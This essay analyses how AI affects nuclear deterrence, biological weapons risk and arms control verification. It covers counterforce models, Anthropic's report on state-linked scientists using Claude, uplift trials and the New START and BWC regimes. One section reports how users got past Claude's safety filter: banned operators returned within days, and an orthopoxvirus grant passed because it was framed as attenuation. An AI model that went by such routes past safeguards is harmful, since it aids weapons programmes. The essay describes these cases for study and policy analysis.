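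(1 − (1 − *dk*)(1 − *m*))¹⁰⁰

| Found | Destroyed once found | Stopped by defence | Launchers surviving, on average | Chance of no retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 19 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 99% | 0 | 2 | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 19 | 15% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 2 | 82% |

Pimpale is right that missile defence matters. Without a defence, an attacker that finds and destroys 99 percent of launchers still faces an 87 percent chance of retaliation. With the defence, the risk of losing at least one city is 18 percent. That risk would rise to 42 percent if each missile carried three warheads and the defence had to stop them separately.

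Submarines further reduce the attacker's chance of complete success. If the enemy had five at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one in time, the chance of destroying all five would be 77 percent. The chance of destroying every launcher and submarine would then be about 63 percent, even in the best row of the table.

The model's least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. One piece of software would be looking for all 100 launchers, so a trick that hid one could hide them all. If an attacker's system works perfectly 98 percent of the time and fails completely the other 2 percent, two launchers survive on average, as in the second row. But independent errors would usually leave the attacker facing a few surviving launchers and almost never more than six, while shared errors would probably leave none but could leave all 100.

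Shared errors can therefore make a strike look more attractive, and the attacker cannot measure these errors. A system with a 2 percent chance of failing completely each time it is used would pass 50 exercises in a row 36 percent of the time. Exercises also cannot fully imitate the real target, since the enemy may have saved its best tricks for a war. Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials announced that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and most presidents would presumably ask how the claim had been checked.

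Decoys and dispersal lower the attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation. If the country adds 400 convincing decoys to its 100 launchers and the attacker has 200 warheads, the attacker will hit only about 40 real launchers on average, however accurate the warheads are. If the country hides its launchers during a crisis alert and the share that the attacker finds drops from 99 to 80 percent, the chance of no retaliation in the last row falls from 82 to 12 percent.

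### Who adapts faster

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think defenders will usually keep up, because their countermeasures are cheap and do not require AI as good as the attacker's. A country can cover roads with netting, drive launchers faster or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Pimpale accepts most of this but argues that the side with better AI will find ways to defeat the countermeasures sooner.

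On land, the defender seems to have the advantage once it knows about the threat, because it can put up netting in months, while a new kind of satellite takes the attacker at least a year. The attacker's best chance is therefore to keep its tracking system secret and strike while the launchers are still in their garrisons. But missile defence on the scale Pimpale describes would be impossible to hide, and a country that saw its rival put 100,000 interceptors into orbit would be unlikely to leave its launchers in garrison. Pimpale acknowledges that missile defence suits an open build-up better than a secret one. This makes it difficult to combine a surprise attack with the defence that is supposed to make it safe.

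States do not always build countermeasures, even cheap ones. Russia never built the shelters that might have saved its bombers in 2025, and the Soviet navy operated noisy submarines for years. The sceptics' stronger argument is that an attacker could never be sure of success. According to the chapter *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists about deterrence hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to discourage most attackers.

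That argument applies to a calm decision to attack. It is less reassuring in a crisis, when a leader who expects war anyway may prefer an 18 percent risk to a larger one. It also largely leaves out the opposing government, which has to plan for the possibility that its rival is overconfident.

### What a frightened government might do

Pimpale expects the fear of a disarming strike to change policy before anyone can carry one out. Eliason and Lynch similarly argue in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm* that pursuing Golden Dome could threaten what China and Russia regard as a secure ability to retaliate, whether or not the technology works. They think this could lead to either a costly arms race or new arms control among the three powers.

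The obvious response is to build more weapons. The Pentagon estimates that China went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025 and may have 1,000 by 2030. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes such build-ups as one way to offset better tracking. In the best row of the table, going from 100 launchers to 400 would cut the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 82 percent to 45 percent. But the rival sees 300 more missiles that could also be used in a first strike. No treaty limits remain between Washington and Moscow, so neither is obliged to hold back. And if AI makes interceptors cheaper than missiles, the side adding missiles will eventually lose the race.

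A government can also plan to launch its missiles as soon as sensors indicate an attack, so that the enemy's warheads hit empty silos. The danger is that it could launch in response to a false alarm. According to Pimpale, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call one night in 1980 saying that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. He was a minute away from calling Carter when a second call told him it was a mistake. American officials have generally preferred to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions before launching land-based missiles, but China and Russia appear to be moving towards launch on warning.

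Leaders would have little time to check a warning. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but one fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns that AI could further shorten the time for human judgement and expose leaders to automation bias. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. They are unlikely to do so while they believe that an attack would destroy their missiles if they waited to launch them.

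Delegating launch authority protects against an attack on the leadership. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically. Pimpale believes it passed the decision to officers in a bunker, and cites a retired Soviet general who said that planners had considered full automation and rejected it as too likely to start a war by accident. With delegation, people far from the capital might have to decide whether their government still existed, as Saddam's commanders might have had to in 1991. An enemy that jammed their communications to gain time could cause the launch it was trying to prevent.

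The lagging country could also attack its rival's AI before it produces a military advantage. Pimpale lists options ranging from cutting off chips and sabotaging the training of new models to killing researchers and bombing data centres. A country could deny sabotage, but not a missile attack. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, so officers watching a missile approach could not tell whether its target was a data centre or the president. They also could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead. The lagging country would have to act early, since destroying a data centre does not remove the weapons that AI has already helped to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a state has a motive for preventive war if it merely believes that AI will give its rival total dominance.

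A treaty would be safer than any of these, but Pimpale expects the terms to be harsh. The leading country would bargain based on the strength it expects to have in five years, so it would demand more than the present balance of power seems to justify. The weaker country might do better to accept those terms than to wait, though its leaders would find accepting them very hard to explain at home.

### From precision weapons to biological ones

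If a government decided that its missiles could no longer get through, it might look for another way to retaliate. Pimpale discusses nuclear bombs designed to maximize fallout, which a country would explode on its own territory so that the wind carried the fallout abroad. The threat is barely credible because most of the fallout would land nearby and kill the country's own people, and an attacker could destroy the bombs at their fixed sites. Pimpale names biological weapons as the other possibility but has withheld the detailed analysis.

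A race in precision weapons could start a biological one if better sensors and missile defences convinced a weaker nuclear power that it could not retaliate. That power might then begin a secret biological programme as insurance. Its rival might find signs of the programme and, unable to tell how far it had gone, start its own. Each step is possible, but no known case has followed the whole sequence.

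The main objection is that a secret weapon cannot deter. In the inequality used for Iraq, a weapon that the attacker has never heard of adds nothing to *C*, the expected cost of retaliation. Pimpale likewise argues that a country that builds any doomsday weapon has to announce it. A country that announced a biological weapon would be admitting a treaty breach, and it would make enemies of countries outside the quarrel, since a contagious disease could reach them too. Its rival would also know to prepare defences, so the threat would lose value over time.

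A government might instead hint that it has a biological weapon, as Israel hints about its nuclear weapons, but the hint would be much easier to dismiss. Outsiders have good reason to believe that Israel's arsenal exists, and they know roughly what a nuclear weapon would do. Nobody would have seen the biological weapon, and even its owner could not predict its effects.

A state afraid of a disarming strike also has better options than biological weapons. It can build more missiles, hide them better or find other ways to deliver nuclear warheads. Russia, for instance, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to bypass missile defences and reach coastal cities. China, which has strong reasons to fear American counterforce, has visibly responded with more missiles and faster warning. This evidence does not show either country turning to biological weapons because of the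 threat of precision strikes.

The objection does not fully refute the hypothesis, because governments also build weapons for reasons other than deterrence. The Soviet biological weapons programme was secret and so could not have deterred anyone, yet it grew, and some of those involved apparently saw it as a weapon to use after a nuclear war had begun. A future general who believed their country's missiles would fail could make the same case to a frightened leadership, and better sensors and interceptors on the other side would make that case more persuasive.

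## State-linked scientists and AI models, 2025 to 2026

A government that started a biological weapons programme today would have scientists who already use AI. Most of the public evidence about how such scientists use it comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published on 10 September 2026. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. Anthropic knows of no other company that has published evidence of this kind.

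### Five cases in biology

In May 2026 Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic was also worried that a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak, because chikungunya circulates naturally.

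The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties. They worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and the platform hid their locations. Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya work, and Anthropic infers from them that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

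| Subject | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | A military research institute | Edited research write-ups, after the filter had blocked the grant application |
| Bird flu in mammals | An institution that Anthropic calls credible | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A state-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
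| Animal venoms | A state-supported programme, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Helped to build a catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones |
| Redesigned toxins | A national research programme | Helped with the computer work and wrote quarterly progress reports |

The bird flu project was at an early stage, but the data suggested that the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. All the exchanges used Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help mostly clerical. The orthopoxvirus application went to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filter did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be just as useful to someone trying to keep a virus dangerous.

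Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It wrote that the people involved were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm. It told a reporter it did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for weapons, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both peaceful and military use.

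### How much the disguises prove

Anthropic treats the hidden locations as one of several warning signs, but they are weak evidence of what a user is doing. Because the company does not serve these countries, a scientist there who wants help with a paper on crop yields also has to hide their location. Most of the 35 efforts were harmless, and the people behind them presumably reached Claude by similar routes.

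The military institute is better evidence, though armies also have good reasons to study infectious disease. Soldiers catch chikungunya and might face an enemy who uses it. The most suspicious detail may be in the toxin case, where the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. But the researcher may have been hiding unpublished work from competitors, as other scientists do.

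Outsiders cannot check any of this because the names are missing. Anthropic also had its own interests. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that a researcher had resigned two days earlier over safety concerns. Critics have dismissed warnings from inside the industry as marketing. Still, a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left out the operator who returned within days and the grant application that its model wrote in an hour.

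The bigger limitation is that Anthropic sees only the people who use Claude. A weapons programme that took secrecy seriously would run a model on its own computers, which is possible with good open-weight models that anyone can download. The cases may therefore over-represent scientists who had little to hide, or thought they had nothing to hide.

Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that institutions tied to "state actors of concern" are doing significant dual-use research and want to use American models for it. It does not see them as a sign of imminent biological threats that Claude has made worse.

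### Missiles, drones and targeting software

The same document describes six cases of conventional weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

A group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once in separate roles, such as writing guidance software and reviewing the code. They test-fired a guided rocket and asked Claude within hours why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

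A small team of Russian freelancers wrote control software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed it to let an onboard AI model choose targets, including people, and order the explosion without asking a human. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. The team claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic did not think it was a state organisation.

A researcher in China built software for planning attacks on air defences. Anthropic linked the researcher to state institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The software ranked radars, missile batteries and command posts by value and vulnerability, and worked out which to suppress first. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including an early-warning radar, several air bases and a command bunker. Another user in China drafted a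 proposal of more than 200 pages for a weapon to intercept torpedoes. The other two cases involved buying goods for Russian defence customers and collecting public information on American directed-energy weapons.

In most of these cases, the users already had the hardware and expertise, and Claude did work they would otherwise have given to software engineers or clerks. China can hire as many engineers as it likes, so it mainly saved time, but the group in Yemen may have gained more.

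Anthropic could work out what these people were doing much more easily, because software that ranks air bases in Taiwan for attack has no obvious civilian use, while a study of how bird flu adapts to mammals has several.

### What the uplift trials measured

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more someone can do with AI than with other available tools, usually the internet. Early trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several, including an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild gain that could have been due to chance.

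AI models' test scores then rose quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay by one of the people who ran a later trial in a real laboratory. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to get results in the lab.

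Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave a randomly chosen half access to the leading AI models of the time with the safety filters switched off. Both groups could use the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, without a teacher or written instructions, on tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

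Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding against 55 percent, and got further through most procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI found it less useful as the weeks went by. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

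Nine successes are too few to prove that AI does not help, though the headline result is often read that way. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The pooled estimate is more informative, and it makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for beginners using those models.

A second trial found a much bigger effect, but it tested only computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the comparison favored the novices, who had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was also small, with ten people doing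 the written tests and 47 doing the programming tasks. AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some of the uplift may have come from people passing on the model's answer.

The results of the two trials are compatible, because someone can know the right answer and still contaminate a dish of cells. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), starts from the observation that untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge. Chan and colleagues reach a similar view of the literature as a whole, though they also cite a later analysis arguing that researchers have exaggerated the importance of hands-on skill.

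Both trials used models from 2025, which are now well out of date. In a few laboratory tests, a robot following instructions written by an AI model has assembled DNA correctly, so some of the manual steps may eventually be automated. In an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a researcher who works on AI-assisted bioengineering expects automated laboratories of this kind to become more common in the 2030s. Until then, the researcher writes, releasing an AI-designed virus will require a trained technician. But tens of thousands of people have that training, and a state can employ some of them.

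### Viruses designed by AI

In 2025 a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, reported the first working virus genomes designed by AI. *Science* published the study, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and Li, 2026), on 6 August 2026. The team used models that learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text.

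The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The team started from a small natural one that infects *E. coli* and chose 302 of thousands of designs for laboratory tests. Sixteen worked, about 5 percent, according to Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor* (2026). These infect only the natural virus's bacterial host and cannot infect people. The team had excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from the training data. A mixture of the working viruses infected *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to a natural phage, and the team hopes such viruses could one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

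Designing a working genome is harder than designing a working protein. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* explains that even the simplest genome has several genes and control elements that must work together, and a single mutation can ruin it. But the natural phage that the team started from has only 11 genes, whereas an orthopoxvirus has roughly 200. War on the Rocks notes that all the designs that survived were at least 92 percent identical to a known virus. The New York Times (2026) reported that nobody yet knows whether the method would succeed as often with other groups of viruses. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory had confirmed that it worked.

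Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University warned in the same issue of *Science* that no rules yet guarantee the safe handling of AI-designed viruses. But some virologists who use AI themselves think designing a virus is so difficult that AI will add nothing to what the best scientists can already do.

The War on the Rocks article argues that both sides are looking at the wrong problem. It says AI will not invent a plague from nothing, but already helps moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. The main improvement is in the share of designs that work. For proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, the best methods succeeded about once in a thousand attempts in 2022 and about half the time in 2025. The average number of designs a team has to test to find one that works therefore fell from about a thousand to two, which puts the job within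 reach of a small group. These figures are for proteins, and the only comparable success rate for whole viruses is 5 percent.

### What developers no longer rule out

AI companies have become less willing to say that their models are safe from biological misuse. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In 2026, OpenAI gave all three versions of GPT-5.6 the same biological risk rating as GPT-5.

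Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic places Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application, above the lower threshold.

Judging whether a model reaches the higher threshold is getting harder. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company's most capable public model at the time could outperform experts on some very complex biological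 tasks, and could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere.

These assessments describe what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. None of the five biological cases involved the Fable or Mythos models, so the cases cannot show whether the assessments are right. The assessments also rest on less testing than their wording suggests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that the most important evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. So few experts could easily miss a real danger or exaggerate a minor one.

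### From novices to state programmes

Hong and colleagues' trial and the Los Alamos pilot both tested beginners in a real laboratory. Some other trials have included trained biologists. They made up half of the participants in OpenAI's GPT-4 test, but that test involved only written answers. A state programme has advantages the beginners lacked, including experienced staff and years to work. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that trials with novices measure the wrong group because AI will make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous.

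Chan and colleagues suggest that states may gain less from AI in relative terms but more in absolute terms.

| | Chance of success without AI | With AI | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 0.01% | 0.04% | 4 | 0.03 points |
| State programme | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 10 points |

The one state programme would add more expected successes than 300 novices each making a serious attempt, although a trial that reported only ratios would make the novice look like the greater concern. The state's weapon would probably also be much larger. But a government could lose its country if someone traced the attack, while a lone attacker may not care about being traced.

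Nobody knows how much AI models speed up state weapons programmes, because nobody can run a controlled trial on a secret programme. Computer tests show that models can match experts on some tasks, and the Anthropic cases show that state-linked scientists find them useful, but neither shows how much sooner a government would have a weapon. A competent laboratory can write its own grant applications, so if Claude saved it a few weeks of writing, that would be important only if similar savings occurred at many other stages.

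The argument for expecting a large effect is that AI could let experts do much more work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can "raise the ceiling", because an expert can use them to try out far more designs. A programme with its own laboratories could then test the best designs and use the results to improve the next round.

Sceptics reply that design was never the main obstacle. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises an article which accepts that AI lowers some barriers but finds that the biggest bottlenecks are real-world testing and delivery. Past programmes support this. Iraq, for example, filled its bombs with agents known for decades, yet inspectors doubted that the bombs would have worked.

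Consider a hypothetical programme that takes ten years: two for design, three for testing, and five for production and delivery. If AI makes design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the programme still takes 8.2 years. If better designs also fail less often, so that testing takes half as long, the total falls to 6.7 years. Production and delivery take five years in both cases. AI would therefore help a state most if it also reduced the number of failed tests, and the improvement in protein design suggests that it might. No public study has measured this for anything like a weapon.

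### What a rival's intelligence service sees

A civilian laboratory might study how bird flu adapts to mammals so that health officials can recognise a dangerous strain early. An army might do the same work to prepare a vaccine against an enemy's weapon, and a weapons programme might do it to build a weapon. For the first few years, the work could be identical in all three, including the stored samples. An intelligence service that intercepted the grant application would learn what the scientists planned to do but would have to guess their government's purpose.

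The scientists themselves may not know whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic compares its cases with Biopreparat, where most researchers believed that their work was basic or defensive science. The comparison is historically fair, but using it to judge other scientists is dangerous, because once an analyst accepts that honest scientists can serve a weapons programme without knowing it, nothing those scientists say can clear them.

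A government that suspects its rival of developing biological weapons has good reason to expand its own defensive research, perhaps on the same virus. The rival then sees a foreign military laboratory start work on a dangerous pathogen, and expands its own research in turn. Both governments could be honest and still end up with more people handling more dangerous material, and with more apparent evidence against each other. This is a security dilemma even if neither makes a weapon, and it makes laboratory accidents more likely. The history of the Soviet programme gives some reason to doubt that such suspicion leads to actual weapons.

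AI may add to the suspicion by making research cheaper. In a hypothetical example, 500 projects are innocent and five serve weapons. A warning sign, such as military funding, appears in 10 percent of the innocent projects and 80 percent of the weapons projects. An intelligence service would then see 54 suspicious projects, four of which served weapons. If AI doubled the number of innocent projects and the number of weapons projects stayed the same, the service would see 104, still including only four that served weapons. Each warning should then worry the service less than before, but a minister who is told that the number of suspicious projects has nearly doubled will probably worry more.

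AI companies have become a new source of intelligence. If its systems keep a record, Anthropic can read a conversation about experimental design, which satellite photographs of a fermentation plant would not reveal. The company thinks this early insight gives governments a chance to act before a threat matures. But the information is fragmentary, and it can repeat what governments already suspect. The venom research looked suspicious to Anthropic partly because official assessments had already raised concerns about that country's interest in such toxins and in AI for weapons. Anthropic says it shares its findings with governments where appropriate, and an official who received this one and treated it as independent confirmation would be counting the same suspicion twice.

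Rival governments would find American research no easier to interpret. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, ran a pilot study that gave AI to some of its employees to find out whether it would help untrained people with laboratory biology. The paper says the purpose was to understand the risks as well as the benefits, and there is no reason to doubt it. But an analyst in Moscow or Beijing would see an American nuclear weapons laboratory testing AI's effect on biological skills, and might well wonder what it had chosen not to publish.

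## Checking missiles and checking laboratories: New START and the Biological Weapons Convention

Until 2020, American inspectors could visit a Russian missile base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it, and Russian inspectors could do the same in the United States. No treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to enter either country's biological laboratories. One reason is that a warhead is much easier to recognise than the purpose of an experiment. Another is that governments have rejected checks that might have worked, because they feared what inspectors would learn.

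### How New START counted weapons

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its limits. Each country could have at most 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including empty launchers. Counting empty launchers stopped either side from keeping hundreds of spare silos to fill in a crisis.

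Under New START, the United States and Russia counted the warheads actually on each missile. A conventional warhead on a long-range ballistic missile counted the same as a nuclear one, so the treaty limited one kind of precision weapon. Each bomber counted as a single warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count. The treaty left out stored warheads, shorter-range nuclear weapons and most of the conventional missiles that worried Moscow.

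Twice a year each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and a unique number for each missile and bomber. Between lists, it sent a notification whenever a missile moved to another base or left the factory. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications by February 2023. A missile in the wrong place or with an unlisted number would have been evidence of cheating.

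Under New START, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts covered the warheads before showing them, so the inspectors could count them without learning about their design.

Checking a few missiles at random would probably expose large-scale cheating. If a country secretly put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles, ten random checks a year would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them in the first year and a 96 percent chance within three years. If it cheated on only 2 percent, the three-year chance would fall to 45 percent, but cheating on that scale would add few warheads to an arsenal of 1,550.

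### After New START

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases with drones and now wanted to inspect those same bases. He had other reasons, above all Western support for Ukraine, but the conventional attacks on nuclear bombers gave him a plausible argument against nuclear inspections. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

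Compliance with the treaty had therefore gone unchecked for three years when the treaty expired in February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Washington promised a "new era" of nuclear arms control with more countries, but Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China since then.

Russia's statement that it will keep to the old limits for now is a political promise. The 1988 and 1989 agreements on missile launches and large exercises do not depend on New START, and neither does the hotline. China has never accepted a limit on its nuclear arsenal and says that the two larger powers should cut theirs first. It has had an agreement with Russia since 2009 to give notice of missile launches, but it has no such agreement with the United States.

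Satellite images can still be used to count silos, submarines and bombers, but they don't show how many warheads are inside a missile. A country with 300 missiles that carry one warhead each but have room for three could add 600 warheads without building any new launchers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia's deployed missiles carry roughly 1,600 warheads, slightly above the old limit of 1,550. An outside estimate like this is not precise enough to show whether Russia has exceeded the limit, and American planners with similar doubts have a reason to load more warheads onto their own missiles.

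### Chemical weapons: inspectors without full compliance

Chemical weapons are harder to check than missiles but easier to check than biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans them and has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and the factories that make or use certain chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into lists by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Sarin, which has almost no civilian use, is under the tightest controls, while phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, is under much looser ones.

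Before the pandemic, OPCW inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year. They can set their instruments to compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, which protects a company's other formulas. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, but that total covers only what governments chose to declare. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none has done so.

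Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have reportedly continued to use chemical weapons. In October 2025 the United States (2025) told a committee of the UN General Assembly that three OPCW reports had found riot control agents in munitions that Ukrainian forces recovered from the front. Police may use these agents, such as tear gas, but the convention forbids them as a method of warfare. The reports identified the substance but not who had used it. But the United States accused Russia of repeatedly using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that farmers now use to treat soil. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

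Factory inspections could hardly have prevented this, because police can legally use tear gas grenades that are banned as weapons of war, and an inspector cannot know where a grenade will end up. The OPCW also cannot punish a member. It can refer a serious case to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

The OPCW's inspectorate is still useful in Ukraine because governments can argue about a laboratory result from an international body instead of relying only on what each side claims. The OPCW is also working with the new Syrian authorities to find and destroy the chemical weapons left by the Assad government, which had tried to conceal them.

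### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), an anthrax culture may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner wants it for. Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, members may hold biological materials only for permitted purposes, and only in types and quantities that fit those purposes (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The rule covers undiscovered pathogens, so advances in science do not make it obsolete. But it also means that an inspector has to judge intentions, whereas New START inspectors only had to count weapons.

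The amount of material a country imports can sometimes reveal a biological weapons programme. In 1995 UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. That was far more than its hospitals could have used, and in July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Verification is therefore possible in some cases, but these inspectors had unusual powers. The Security Council had granted them after Iraq lost a war, and few governments would accept them voluntarily. Even with those powers, the inspectors needed four years to get an admission.

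BWC members began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant sites, including biological defence laboratories, and would have allowed routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat and would put biological defence work and company secrets at risk. The talks ended without an agreement.

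Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder. A government would have had to keep its weapons work out of every declared laboratory or be ready to explain it to inspectors. Such rules would have made things harder for Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian arm of the Soviet programme. But the American objection had some basis. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without an agent inside, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see how easily others could do it. Officials called both projects defensive, but an inspector who found them might not have believed that, and would have learned a good deal about American fears and weaknesses.

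In a typical year, only about half of the Biological Weapons Convention's members file its annual reports, called confidence-building measures. The reports cover members' laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but nobody has the authority to visit a laboratory and check that a report is accurate.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories there were part of a biological weapons programme. The Pentagon had paid to improve Ukrainian laboratories, under a programme that grew out of efforts to secure weapons materials after the Soviet collapse. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories worked on public health. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls Russia's claims disinformation.

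Russia used both of the treaty's procedures for complaints. It first called a consultative meeting in Geneva, where members could not agree whether Washington and Kyiv had answered its questions. It then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, the first time any country had used that provision. When the Council voted on the request on 2 November 2022, only China joined Russia in supporting it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

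Russia's evidence was weak. It included contracts, lists of pathogens and an American patent for releasing mosquitoes from a drone, none of which showed that anyone in Ukraine was making a weapon. But because inspections were rejected in 2001, Ukraine had no standing body of inspectors to invite and no accepted procedure for clearing its laboratories. Governments therefore mostly judged the complaint by which country they trusted. Inspectors might not have changed Russia's position, but they could have given the ten countries that abstained better evidence.

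### The working group of 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, a month after that vote, the BWC's members agreed to discuss verification again. They set up a working group on strengthening the convention, which has 60 working days over four years and must make every decision by consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the conference, later said that the conference's main achievement was to break a 21-year deadlock, according to a United Nations transcript.

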